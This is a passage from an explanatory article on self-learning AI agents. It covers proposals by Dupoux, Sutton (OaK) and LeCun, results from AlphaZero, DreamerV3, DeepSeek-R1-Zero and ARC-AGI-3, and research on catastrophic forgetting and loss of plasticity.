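The drawback is that the outer loop needs a lot of data, because a whole lifetime gives it only one data point. Dupoux and colleagues expect it to need millions of simulated lifetimes, each with millions of data points, for a total of at least a trillion. That amount alone isn't prohibitive, since the K2 Team pretrained its largest model on about fifteen times as many tokens. But every token in pretraining provides an error signal, whereas the outer loop would get only a million scores from its trillion data points.

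The events of a lifetime also have to happen in order, so the simulator must be fast. If each lifetime contained one year of experience, and a thousand machines each ran a thousand times faster than real time, a million lifetimes would take a year. The simulator would also have to be realistic, with varied sights and sounds, objects to handle and preferably other agents to learn from, which would slow it down. Dupoux and colleagues suggest starting with simple, predictable environments and gradually adding variety. Researchers have so far studied this kind of nested optimisation mostly in fairly simple settings.

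In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton objected that any simulation of the world is "microscopic" beside the real thing and would leave out things such as the wear in a robot's motors and the contents of other people's minds. Dupoux and colleagues have a partial answer, because their simulator only has to produce a good learner, which can then learn about motors and minds from the real world. But System M never changes after birth, so if its rules suited the simulator and not the world, the agent could not correct them.

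### OaK: problems the agent sets itself

Sutton's own design, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), has no evolutionary loop. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking towards a door and stopping there. Knowledge is what the agent learns about where its options lead. According to the blogger galtay's summary of Sutton's 2025 talk, the agent should contain nothing specific to any particular world, should grow from experience at run time rather than in a special training phase, and should have no limit on its sophistication except computing power.

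MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, lists five steps in its notice for a talk by Sutton. A robot in a flat might go through them like this:

1. It creates a feature, a signal that it computes from its observations. One feature might be high whenever the robot is in the kitchen doorway.
2. It sets itself the subproblem of making that feature high.
3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem, which in this case is a way of getting to the doorway.
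4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way.
5. It plans with the model.

Options are meant to let the agent plan in large jumps. A robot that can only predict the next tenth of a second has to look 3,000 steps ahead to plan a five-minute errand. With options for reaching the kitchen and opening a cupboard, it might need only a handful of steps. The agent keeps creating features and options throughout its life. Sutton said at MIT in May 2026 that learning is not enough and that an agent must also "get more complex" while it runs (The Tech, 2026).

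The agent could set itself endless subproblems, but most would be useless. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) examines how to pose good ones. Its simplest example is a grid with two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. Each step on a patch of floor along the direct path to the hallway earns a reward of −1. The best route goes around the patch and takes 18 steps.

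A common way to pose the subproblem is "reach the hallway as quickly as possible", which ignores the cost of the patch. Sutton and Machado's group kept the ordinary rewards and added a bonus for stopping where the chosen feature is high. The agent's payoff for stopping in a state is:

stopping value = estimated value of the state + (w̄ − w) × x

Here x measures how strongly the feature is present, w is the weight the agent currently gives it when estimating value, and w̄ is one of the highest values w takes. For the hallway, w̄ was 1, so a single step on the penalized patch cancels the whole bonus, and the agent learns to go around the patch.

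The researchers then gave a planner accurate models of the single steps and of one option. With the option that went around the patch, the planner found the best route much faster than with single steps alone. With the shortest-path option, it was slower than with single steps alone, so a badly chosen subproblem can evidently slow planning down.

This is good evidence for one part of OaK, in a very small world. Sutton and colleagues also showed that standard algorithms can learn the values, options and models from experience. But in the two-room example, people supplied the feature that marked the hallway. OaK's first step is for the agent to discover such features itself, and the paper does not address how it would do so. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton said he knew of no case in AI where a system had learned a model and then planned with it. MuZero is an obvious counterexample.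 Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models that use abstractions the system has discovered itself, and the narrower claim is easier to defend.

OaK also requires every component to keep learning. Each weight has its own step size, which determines how far the weight moves after an error, and the agent tunes these step sizes according to how well it predicts new data. Weights that hold established knowledge should then barely move. Continual learning in deep networks is step two of the Alberta Plan, the 12-step research plan that Sutton's group published in 2022, and Sutton says it "unlocks everything else". Continual backpropagation, the group's algorithm for this step, regularly adds new random units to a network.

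### LeCun's world model and cost module

LeCun set out his design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a series of actions, a world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores those states. The actor adjusts its proposal to minimize the predicted cost, then the agent carries out the first action and repeats the cycle. Because this is slow, the agent can also train a fast policy to imitate the results of its planning, much as a learner driver's deliberate movements become habits.

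The cost module has two parts. Designers write the intrinsic cost, which measures immediate discomfort, the machine's counterpart of pain or hunger. It stays fixed so that the agent's basic drives can't drift. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost, which makes it a value function with the sign reversed. Suppose a delivery robot considers a trip that would leave it on a distant floor with 5% of its battery. That state has no intrinsic cost yet, but the critic has learned that such states usually lead to a dead battery, so it predicts a high cost and the actor looks for another plan.

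LeCun's world model predicts abstract descriptions rather than every pixel. A self-driving car, for example, needs to predict where other cars will be, but not how each leaf on the trees will move. This kind of prediction is the best-tested part of the design. Dupoux and colleagues report that the V-JEPA family of video models, which predict this way, capture physics better and transfer quickly to robots. LeCun helped develop these models and co-wrote that assessment.

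Another module, the configurator, prepares all the others for the current task. LeCun left open how it would learn to break a complicated task into subgoals, which a robot would need to do to make breakfast. One possible answer is OaK's approach, in which the agent sets its own subproblems.

### What people would still fix by hand

| Design | What people write | What the agent learns during its life |
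|---|---|---|
| Systems A, B and M | The fitness function and the simulated environments | Its perception, world model and policy |
| OaK | The reward and the algorithms for learning and planning | Its features, subproblems, options, world model and step sizes |
| LeCun's 2022 design | The intrinsic cost, the modules and their training methods | Its perception, world model, critic and policy |

Dupoux and colleagues write that the fitness function and the environments are the only handcrafted parts of their system. That list seems incomplete, because people would also have to decide what the numbers in φ can represent, how the program turns them into an agent, and that there should be three systems. Still, their proposal automates more of the engineering than the others do, since the outer loop would determine even the learning rules.

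OaK comes closest to the "meta-methods" Sutton calls for in "The Bitter Lesson", while LeCun's design relies more on human judgement, particularly about what should cause the agent discomfort.

In every case, people still have to specify the agent's purpose, whether as a fitness function, a reward or a cost. This may be harder than it is today, because engineers can correct an LLM between training phases, whereas a fitness function has to score an entire lifetime with a single number. It also affects the agent's behaviour only indirectly, through the drives that the outer loop happens to produce.

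### Who is building what

Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's startup, in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the lab's website describes algorithms that learn from experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying data. Such an agent would not use System M's evening replay. The lab's "holy grail" is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in November the company announced an investment of undisclosed size from Sequoia Capital, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners.

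Oak Lab's published results are much narrower. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes the lab's first research post, on data that mix real patterns with noise. Standard training adjusts all of a network's weights after each error, so the network also learns the noise. Oak Lab's NetworkIDBD gives credit only to signals that help with prediction, and in the lab's own tests it learned the pattern where standard training failed. OaK needs a method like this for its step sizes, but the result doesn't involve an agent that sets itself subproblems or makes plans.

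David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and wrote the "era of experience" essay with Sutton, has founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Its aim, as its investors Huang and Lin describe it in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, is to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining. This is more radical than the essay, which did not reject human data, and more radical than Oak Lab's approach, since Javed doesn't object to pretraining as long as the model keeps learning afterwards.

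LeCun left Meta and founded AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs to develop world models. The Next Web describes the venture as a $1 billion bet. The video models that support his approach were developed while he was at Meta, so they don't yet show what AMI Labs can do.

Even if each company succeeds with its own component, someone will have to make the components work together. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) lists ten properties that an agent should have if it is to learn throughout its life, including a lasting memory, a world model that it keeps revising, and planning at several time scales. The agent should show all ten within one uninterrupted life, in which nobody tells it when a new task begins or resets the world after a mistake. Experiments usually allow such resets, which can rescue an agent from its own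 errors or refill a resource it has used up. The researchers, most of whom work at the London company FractalBrain, know of no published evaluation in which a single agent had all ten properties. They chose the list themselves and call it opinionated, so an agent could lack some of these properties and still be useful.

Builders' estimates of how long this will take differ widely, partly because they are predicting different things. Dupoux and colleagues think that fully autonomous learning systems with a broad scope are "probably decades away". In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton hoped to have a far better form of continual deep learning within "the next couple years", which would complete an early step of his plan. Javed thought the 20-watt agent could be possible in five to ten years, though he conceded that just storing a trillion parameters would probably take more than 20 watts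 with present technology.

Sutton supported Javed's estimate with arithmetic. If computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that will run on 20 watts in 2036 should run on 2,000 watts now. An agent that will run on 20 watts in five years should need only about 200 watts now. Javed believes the right algorithm could already run on less than 2,000 watts, but Oak Lab has yet to find it, and he expects the first systems built this way to perform worse than today's leading models.

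## How general are the systems that have taught themselves?

Nobody has built a complete self-learning agent, but several programs have taught themselves most of what they can do, and some have beaten rivals that started from human examples. The learning method is usually far more general than the program it produces. For example, one algorithm can learn either chess or Go, but the program it trains on chess can't play Go.

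### Board games without human examples

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves in human games and then improved by playing against itself. In Nature in 2017, David Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, which skipped the human games and began with random weights. For any position, its network gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before every move, a search used these to explore about 1,600 continuations, and it usually found a better move than the one the network had rated highest. Training then moved the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimate closer to the actual result. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

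After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The two programs also differed in their networks and search, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of human data. Two other comparisons isolate that effect better. Silver's team trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours. The team also trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, and it won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and had some hand-designed inputs.

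This suggests that human data can be a handicap, though the hand-designed inputs may explain part of the gap. A system that starts from human data can still surpass human level. AlphaGo Master had already won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, because it kept learning from self-play after its initial training on human data.

AlphaZero, which Silver's team presented in Science in 2018, applied nearly the same algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading engine whose method of evaluating positions people had refined by hand for years, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It also won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program. Silver and Sutton write that AlphaZero found fundamentally new strategies, which changed how people play chess and Go.

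The chess training took only nine hours, but the system played 44 million games in that time, using thousands of specialised chips. A person who played ten games a day for 80 years would finish fewer than 300,000.

People gave AlphaZero the rules of each game, which let it simulate future moves perfectly. They also chose the games, defined winning as the goal, and designed the network and the search. AlphaZero trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so only the method is general, and it applies only to two-player games with known rules and no hidden information.

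StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information and a vast number of possible actions, was harder to learn without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of human players in 2019, and Silver and Sutton count the game among reinforcement learning's successes, but AlphaStar started by imitating recorded human games. When Oriol Vinyals and colleagues removed the human data in a test, the resulting players were much weaker. Random clicking in StarCraft hardly ever produces a working army, so a beginner has little success to learn from, whereas a beginner who plays Go at random still finishes the game and finds out who won.

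### One configuration for 150 tasks

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually need an expert to retune their settings for each new kind of task. Danijar Hafner and colleagues designed DreamerV3 to avoid this. In a 2025 Nature paper, they described using a single configuration on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, three-dimensional mazes and the building game Minecraft.

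DreamerV3 compresses each image into a short code and learns a world model that predicts the next code and reward from the current code and an action. It then practises inside the model. A policy proposes actions, the model predicts 15 steps ahead, and a value function estimates the reward after that.

Several techniques make fixed settings possible. One deals with the fact that some tasks pay rewards of 1 and others pay thousands. For such quantities, the networks predict a compressed version:

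symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

A value of 1 becomes about 0.7 and a value of 1,000 becomes about 6.9, so errors on tasks with large rewards don't dominate learning, and small rewards still affect it.

With these settings, DreamerV3 did far better than PPO, a widely used general-purpose algorithm, and generally matched or beat algorithms that specialists had tuned for particular sets of tasks. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a hand-designed sequence of lessons. To reach a diamond, a player must first gather wood, make tools, mine stone and smelt iron. An earlier OpenAI system had learned to collect diamonds with the help of about 70,000 hours of video of people playing.

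However, the researchers guided DreamerV3 towards diamonds by rewarding it for each of 12 milestones, from collecting the first log to making an iron pickaxe and mining the diamond itself. The milestones outlined the solution, although the agent still had to work out how to reach each one. The researchers also made the task easier by replacing the crafting menus with single commands and making blocks break faster.

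The same settings worked for every task, but Hafner's team trained a new agent for each one, so the Minecraft agent could not drive one of the simulated robots. The Minecraft agent also learned slowly by human standards. Its training ran for 100 million steps, or almost two months of non-stop play at 20 steps a second.

### A learning rule that no person wrote

People wrote the rules by which AlphaZero and DreamerV3 learn. In a paper also published in Nature in 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind had a machine find the rule instead. They trained many agents on many games at once. A second network, the meta-network, received each agent's recent predictions, actions and rewards, and produced targets for the agent to move towards. In an ordinary algorithm, a formula written by a researcher supplies these targets.

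After the agents had updated themselves several times, a program calculated how a small change to the meta-network would have changed their later rewards, and adjusted the meta-network in the direction that raised them. This resembles the outer loop that Dupoux and colleagues propose, but it gets more information from each life. The calculation gives the direction in which to change every weight in the learning rule, while evolution would have only the fact that one newborn scored higher than another to go on.

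Oh's team first discovered a rule on 57 Atari games, where it outscored the best hand-designed rules, including the one behind MuZero. To test whether the rule merely suited Atari, the researchers froze it and used it to train new agents on ProcGen, a set of games they had not used in the discovery. It beat the published methods there too. A second rule, which they discovered on 103 environments, did about as well on Atari and better on several unfamiliar benchmarks, so more varied experience had evidently produced a more general rule.

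Of all these experiments, this one supports Sutton's bitter lesson most directly, because the machine improved on the learning algorithm itself, which researchers had designed by hand. People still chose the environments and rewards, designed the networks, and decided that some of the agent's predictions should represent future reward, while leaving the meaning of others open. The new rule is general in the way DreamerV3 is. It can train an agent for an unfamiliar game, but the agent has to learn that game from scratch.

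### Reasoning without worked examples

With DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 language model, the Chinese company DeepSeek tested how much trial and error could add to a network already trained on a large amount of text. Developers usually taught models to reason by showing them worked solutions. DeepSeek gave its model questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, science and coding, without worked solutions.

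For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave rewards of equal weight for being correct and for following the required format. Training then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Leaving format aside, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the words of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so it has to get some answers right before it can improve.

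On AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer as it began to check its steps and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. Silver and Sutton quote DeepSeek's description of the method as "simply provide it with the right incentives".

That description leaves out R1-Zero's starting point, a model that DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which surely included many people's solutions to mathematics problems. DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. People also chose the questions and wrote the programs that checked the answers. R1-Zero taught itself to use what it had learned in pretraining, rather than teaching itself mathematics from nothing.

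In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared several models before and after reinforcement learning to test how much the training adds. The trained models did better with one attempt per question, but the original models solved more of the questions at least once when given hundreds of attempts. Much of the gain in those models therefore came from finding good answers more reliably, and the training had narrowed the range of approaches they tried. The result applies to the training methods of that time, and longer or more varied training may add abilities that the original model lacks.

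R1-Zero's gains were also uneven. It remained weak at writing and at answering open-ended questions, which no simple program can mark. Rewarding only correct answers had made the model more capable but did not encourage legible reasoning. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance.

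### Choosing what to explore

In all these experiments, people decided which tasks the system would practise. A November 2026 result from Induction Labs, an AI company, comes closer to self-learning in that respect. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), a model explored a computer terminal (a text window for typing commands) on its own, and its discoveries became training data. The method, which Li calls "intrinsic discovery", produced up to five times more diverse states. A model trained on this data beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on AgentWorldBench-Terminal-V2, a test it had not trained on.

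The trained system is a world model of the terminal, so it presumably predicts what the computer will do after a command. That helps with planning, but a system that predicts well can still be poor at deciding what to type. Li's method used no human-supervised data "in that stage", which is a narrower claim than using no human data at all. Reaching diverse states is also not valuable in itself, since an agent could reach endless new ones by creating files with random names.

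The model beat GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is little evidence that choosing its own experience helped, because it had specialised in terminals and Sol is a general model. A better test would train three copies of the same model on equal amounts of data, one on data from its own choices, one on data from random commands and one on data from tasks that people picked. If the first copy did best, including on software it had never used, that would be strong evidence for self-directed learning. For now, the result makes it plausible that a model can collect useful training data for itself in one digital environment.

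### The strongest systems started from human text

The leading models of December 2026 are far more general than any system that learned without human data. Each can write software, operate computers, answer medical questions and prove theorems with a single set of weights. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, released in September, came from combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. It scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

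Models of this kind have also proved new mathematical results. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The conjecture states that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, one can choose loops that cover every link exactly twice. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also mentions OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids under an outside force, and a proof by Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

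These results are strong evidence against a firm ceiling on systems that start from human data, because the proofs did not appear in anything people had written. The results are still consistent with Silver and Sutton's narrower claim that imitation alone has a ceiling. They count more heavily against the belief that a system should avoid human data from the start, which is the approach of Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence.

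Experience probably contributed a good deal. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check many answers and some proofs without an expert. R1-Zero shows how much a pretrained model can gain from such practice. But it is hard to say how much of the recent progress came from practice, because the companies don't publish experiments comparing the same model, trained with and without reinforcement learning, on the same open problem. People also helped by choosing the problems and, in Alpöge's case, by working with the model.

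A system that started from nothing might one day overtake the models that began with human text. In Go, AlphaGo Zero took about a day to overtake a program that only imitated people. But a game of Go ends with a clear winner after a few hundred moves, whereas a system starting from nothing in mathematics would first have to discover which questions are worth asking. Nobody has shown such a system overtaking the others in mathematics, let alone across the range of tasks that language models perform.

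### Learning an unfamiliar game

Breadth is only one sense of generality. Advocates of self-learning might reply that an LLM knows a lot but can't learn quickly when it meets something new. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests this with small turn-based games. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions at each step. There are no instructions and no stated goal, so the player has to work out what the shapes are, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

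*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out the scoring, which counts every action, including those spent on exploring. If h is a baseline number of actions from people seeing the game for the first time, and a is the number the AI system used, then for each level it completes:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

If people need 20 actions to finish a level, a system that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. A system that tries every option therefore scores close to zero even if it eventually succeeds. The final score combines the level scores within each game and then averages across games.

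A score of 100% matches human performance, and people can solve every game. In March, the best verified score for a leading model was 0.51%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. The table gives later scores from ARC Prize and Faisal's article. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its earlier reasoning between moves, and software condenses long histories.

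| Player | Standard setup | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different setups. In the same setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still a large gain. But memory made a big difference. With the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, far more than with maximum effort in the standard setup.

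It seems fair to let a model keep its earlier reasoning, since human players remember why they made their last move. OpenAI found that two general settings, one for retaining reasoning and one for condensing it, tripled Sol's score without adding any knowledge about the games. With them, Sol solved all six levels of one game in which the leading models had solved no level beyond the first in the official setup.

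Other teams supplied more of the method. Zeng and colleagues' software, Schema, has a model write the game's rules as a program, test it against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Schema scored about 99% on the public games using two Claude models. The stronger model replayed any game on which the first scored below 80. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with an agent system called AVO. Neither result shows that a model would have come up with such a procedure on its own.

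GPT-6 Astra apparently did something similar without Schema. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt reports that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In effect, it built a small world model in its notes, while the network's weights stayed the same.

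This counts against the claim that only a system that updates its weights can adapt to something new. Smaller models can also adapt without updating their weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open-source LLM that ran offline on a single graphics card. The agent tried a few actions at a time and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games or using a learned exploration strategy.

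Systems that learn such games from scratch have done much worse. The company Tufa Labs won a 2025 preview contest with a small network that learned while playing which actions would change the screen. It scored about 13%, but under earlier scoring rules and on different games, so the number isn't directly comparable. Learning from scratch is harder because a network with random weights has to find out that objects exist and tend to stay where they are, while an LLM can start by guessing that a blue square is a key.

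ARC-AGI-3 deliberately uses only basic knowledge that people have before they play. Its scores therefore measure how well a system learns from a good starting point, which an LLM gets from human text and, Zador would say, an animal gets from its genome. The results are good evidence that a rich starting point makes new learning faster, but they don't show that an agent must gather the early experience itself.

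There is still reason to doubt how far the skill extends. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus welcomes Astra's symbolic world models but calls their robustness "THE key question". He expects Astra to perform best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. In *Import AI 469* (2026), Clark describes a second test, DiG-bench, whose 70 games also have unwritten rules, and sees "some creative intuition" in Claude Fable's play. That makes it less likely that the skill is limited to ARC's puzzles, but it doesn't show that the skill extends beyond games.

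Even a long ARC-AGI-3 game is short compared with a lifetime. The rules stay the same while the player works them out, and a mistake sets the player back only a few moves. In the standard setup, a model's notes last for only one game, so Astra begins the next with the same weights and no memory of the games it has already won.

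## Can an AI keep learning without losing what it knows?

GPT-6 Astra could carry its experience from one game to the next if it updated its weights in between. But a network that trains on each new experience tends to lose skills it already has, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and to gradually lose its ability to learn new ones, which is called loss of plasticity. The two problems have different causes, so a fix for one may not help with the other.

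### Why new learning overwrites old

Forgetting happens because different tasks use the same weights. Take a robot hand that has to decide how hard to grip a cup. It calculates the force, in newtons, from two weights, s and p:

force = s × (1 for any cup) + p × (1 if the cup is paper, otherwise 0)

Both weights start at 0. The robot first practises with ceramic mugs, which need 6 newtons, so s rises to 6. Then it practises with paper cups, which need only 2. At first it squeezes them with 6 newtons, which is 4 too many. Both inputs are 1 for a paper cup, so training lowers both weights by the same amount, to s = 4 and p = −2. The robot now grips paper cups correctly, because 4 − 2 = 2. But it grips mugs with 4 newtons and drops them.

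The network could have handled both kinds of cup with s = 6 and p = −4. Training didn't find that solution because the data no longer included mugs, which would have shown that s was already right. LLMs have the same problem on a huge scale. Javed told Sequoia Capital that updating a whole model on a single example badly damages what it knew before, which is why Cursor updates its model in batches.

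### Replay and protected weights

One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. If the robot goes back to the mugs, s returns to 6. The next round with paper cups gives s = 5 and p = −3, and the paper-cup round after that gives s = 5.5 and p = −3.5. As the robot keeps alternating between mugs and paper cups, the weights approach 6 and −4.

The biological model is hippocampal replay. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) reviews the neuroscience and reports that replay during sleep strengthens memories, reorganises them and helps transfer them to the cortex. Engineers often use a cruder version. When companies have a lot of new data, they usually discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars each time for an LLM. Replaying a small sample of the old data is cheaper, but the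 system has to store the sample and choose it well.

The second remedy protects the weights that matter most to old skills. If s stays fixed at 6 while the robot practises with paper cups, p has to do all the changing and goes straight to −4. The best-known method of this kind is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017. After a task, it estimates how much the network's performance depends on each weight. Training on the next task then minimises:

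error on the new task + λ × the sum over all weights of importance × (weight − old value)²

An important weight can still change, but changing it incurs a large penalty, scaled by λ. The method's name refers to synaptic consolidation, in which the brain stabilises new memories soon after learning. However, after enough tasks, nearly every weight is important to at least one of them, which leaves the network little capacity to learn more.

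### How a network becomes unable to learn

Loss of plasticity can happen even when the old tasks no longer matter. In many networks, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Training sometimes pushes a unit's weights so far that the sum is negative for every input. The unit is then called dead, because its output is always zero and small changes to its weights have no effect, so backpropagation doesn't change them. Another common kind of unit squeezes its sum into the range from 0 to 1. A sum of 10 gives about 0.99995 and a sum of 11 gives about 0.99998, so a unit with sums this large is called saturated and hardly responds to training.

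The main evidence that this happens on a large scale comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a Nature paper that Sutton co-wrote. They turned ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell apart two kinds of thing, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 training images. The tasks did not get harder on average, so falling accuracy would mean that the network was learning less well.

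On early tasks, the best networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixels. In another test, a network learned 5 classes of images, then 10, and so on up to 100, and kept training on the old classes so that forgetting wouldn't affect the result. At first the earlier training helped. By the end, the network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 classes.

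The team also used PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. It improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, although the task had not changed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every attempt. Researchers usually stop such experiments at around 3 million steps, which is too early to see the collapse.

In the failing networks, many units had gone dormant, the weights had grown, and the remaining units had become more alike. Some standard tools made the problem worse. With Adam, probably the most widely used method for adjusting step sizes, about 60% of the units died in a test with scrambled images of handwritten digits.

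### Continual backpropagation

A new network learns well partly because its random starting weights give it a variety of units. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps restoring some of that variety:

1. Start with small random weights, as usual.
2. For each example, make a prediction and adjust the weights by ordinary backpropagation.
3. Update every hidden unit's utility, a running estimate of how much it contributes to the next layer: new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |output| × sum of |outgoing weights|.
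4. Add one to every unit's age. Only units above a minimum age can be replaced.
5. Multiply the number of these older units in each layer by a tiny replacement rate, and add the result to a running count.
6. When the count passes 1, find the older unit with the lowest utility. Give it new random incoming weights, set its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero, and subtract 1 from the count.

In the 100-class test, the last layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 0.00001, so the algorithm replaced roughly one unit in that layer every 200 updates. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb the network's answers before it has learned anything useful, and the minimum age keeps it from being replaced while it learns.

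This eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-class test and gave the best results on the ImageNet tasks. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, the network reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, while a new network needed about 125. Its final accuracy was only slightly higher than the new network's.

The biological parallel is looser here than for replay. Brains form and prune synapses throughout life, but the team compares its method to variation and selection in evolution and behaviour, not to a particular brain circuit.

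Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires a source of randomness, which gradient descent (the step-by-step reduction of error that backpropagation makes possible) doesn't supply. Their own results only partly support this. On the ImageNet tasks, L2 regularisation, an old technique that keeps the weights small, let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks without added randomness. It fell short in other tests, including the one with scrambled digits. In the walking experiments, the team had to combine continual backpropagation with some L2 regularisation, because without the regularisation the results depended too much on the exact settings.

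Later work suggests other possible solutions. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks don't lose plasticity, although they can represent only simple relationships. If the nonlinear units are at fault, a better kind of unit might keep a network plastic without replacing units during training. Other researchers blame the curvature of the error surface, according to titles cited in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026).

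It is also unclear how much this matters for LLMs. Dohare and colleagues used small networks because a systematic study of LLMs would have been too expensive. They expect little benefit for a model that companies fine-tune only a few times, since the damage builds up over many tasks. An agent that kept learning for years while in use would be much more exposed to this damage.

### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

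Sutton described catastrophic forgetting this way in the Sequoia Capital interview. To prevent it, he would give every weight its own step size, as in OaK, and most step sizes would be tiny. He would also add new random units so that the network has somewhere to store new knowledge. Separate step sizes would certainly help the robot hand. If the step size of s were a tenth of that of p, practice with paper cups would lower s only to about 5.6, and the robot might well still be able to hold its mugs.

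But the robot would first have to find out that s should change slowly, and doing the same for billions of weights is much harder. The published evidence for continual backpropagation is about plasticity. The Nature paper states that in its current form the algorithm "does not tackle the forgetting problem", because it measures a unit's usefulness only on current data. It could make forgetting worse, because a unit that recognises snow contributes nothing all summer and the algorithm might replace it before winter. The team suggests a longer-term measure of usefulness as a possible fix.

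Sutton has yet to combine the two parts well, and Javed added that nobody could simply apply the new algorithms to an existing LLM. The algorithms have to learn the step sizes along with the knowledge, so a company would need to train a new model from scratch.

The claim that forgetting is "curable" is therefore a forecast, and it can't mean that an agent would remember everything. If the world is far bigger than any agent, as Sutton believes, an agent has to give up some old knowledge to make room for new. A successful cure would make it lose the least useful knowledge first.

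### Memories that change at different speeds

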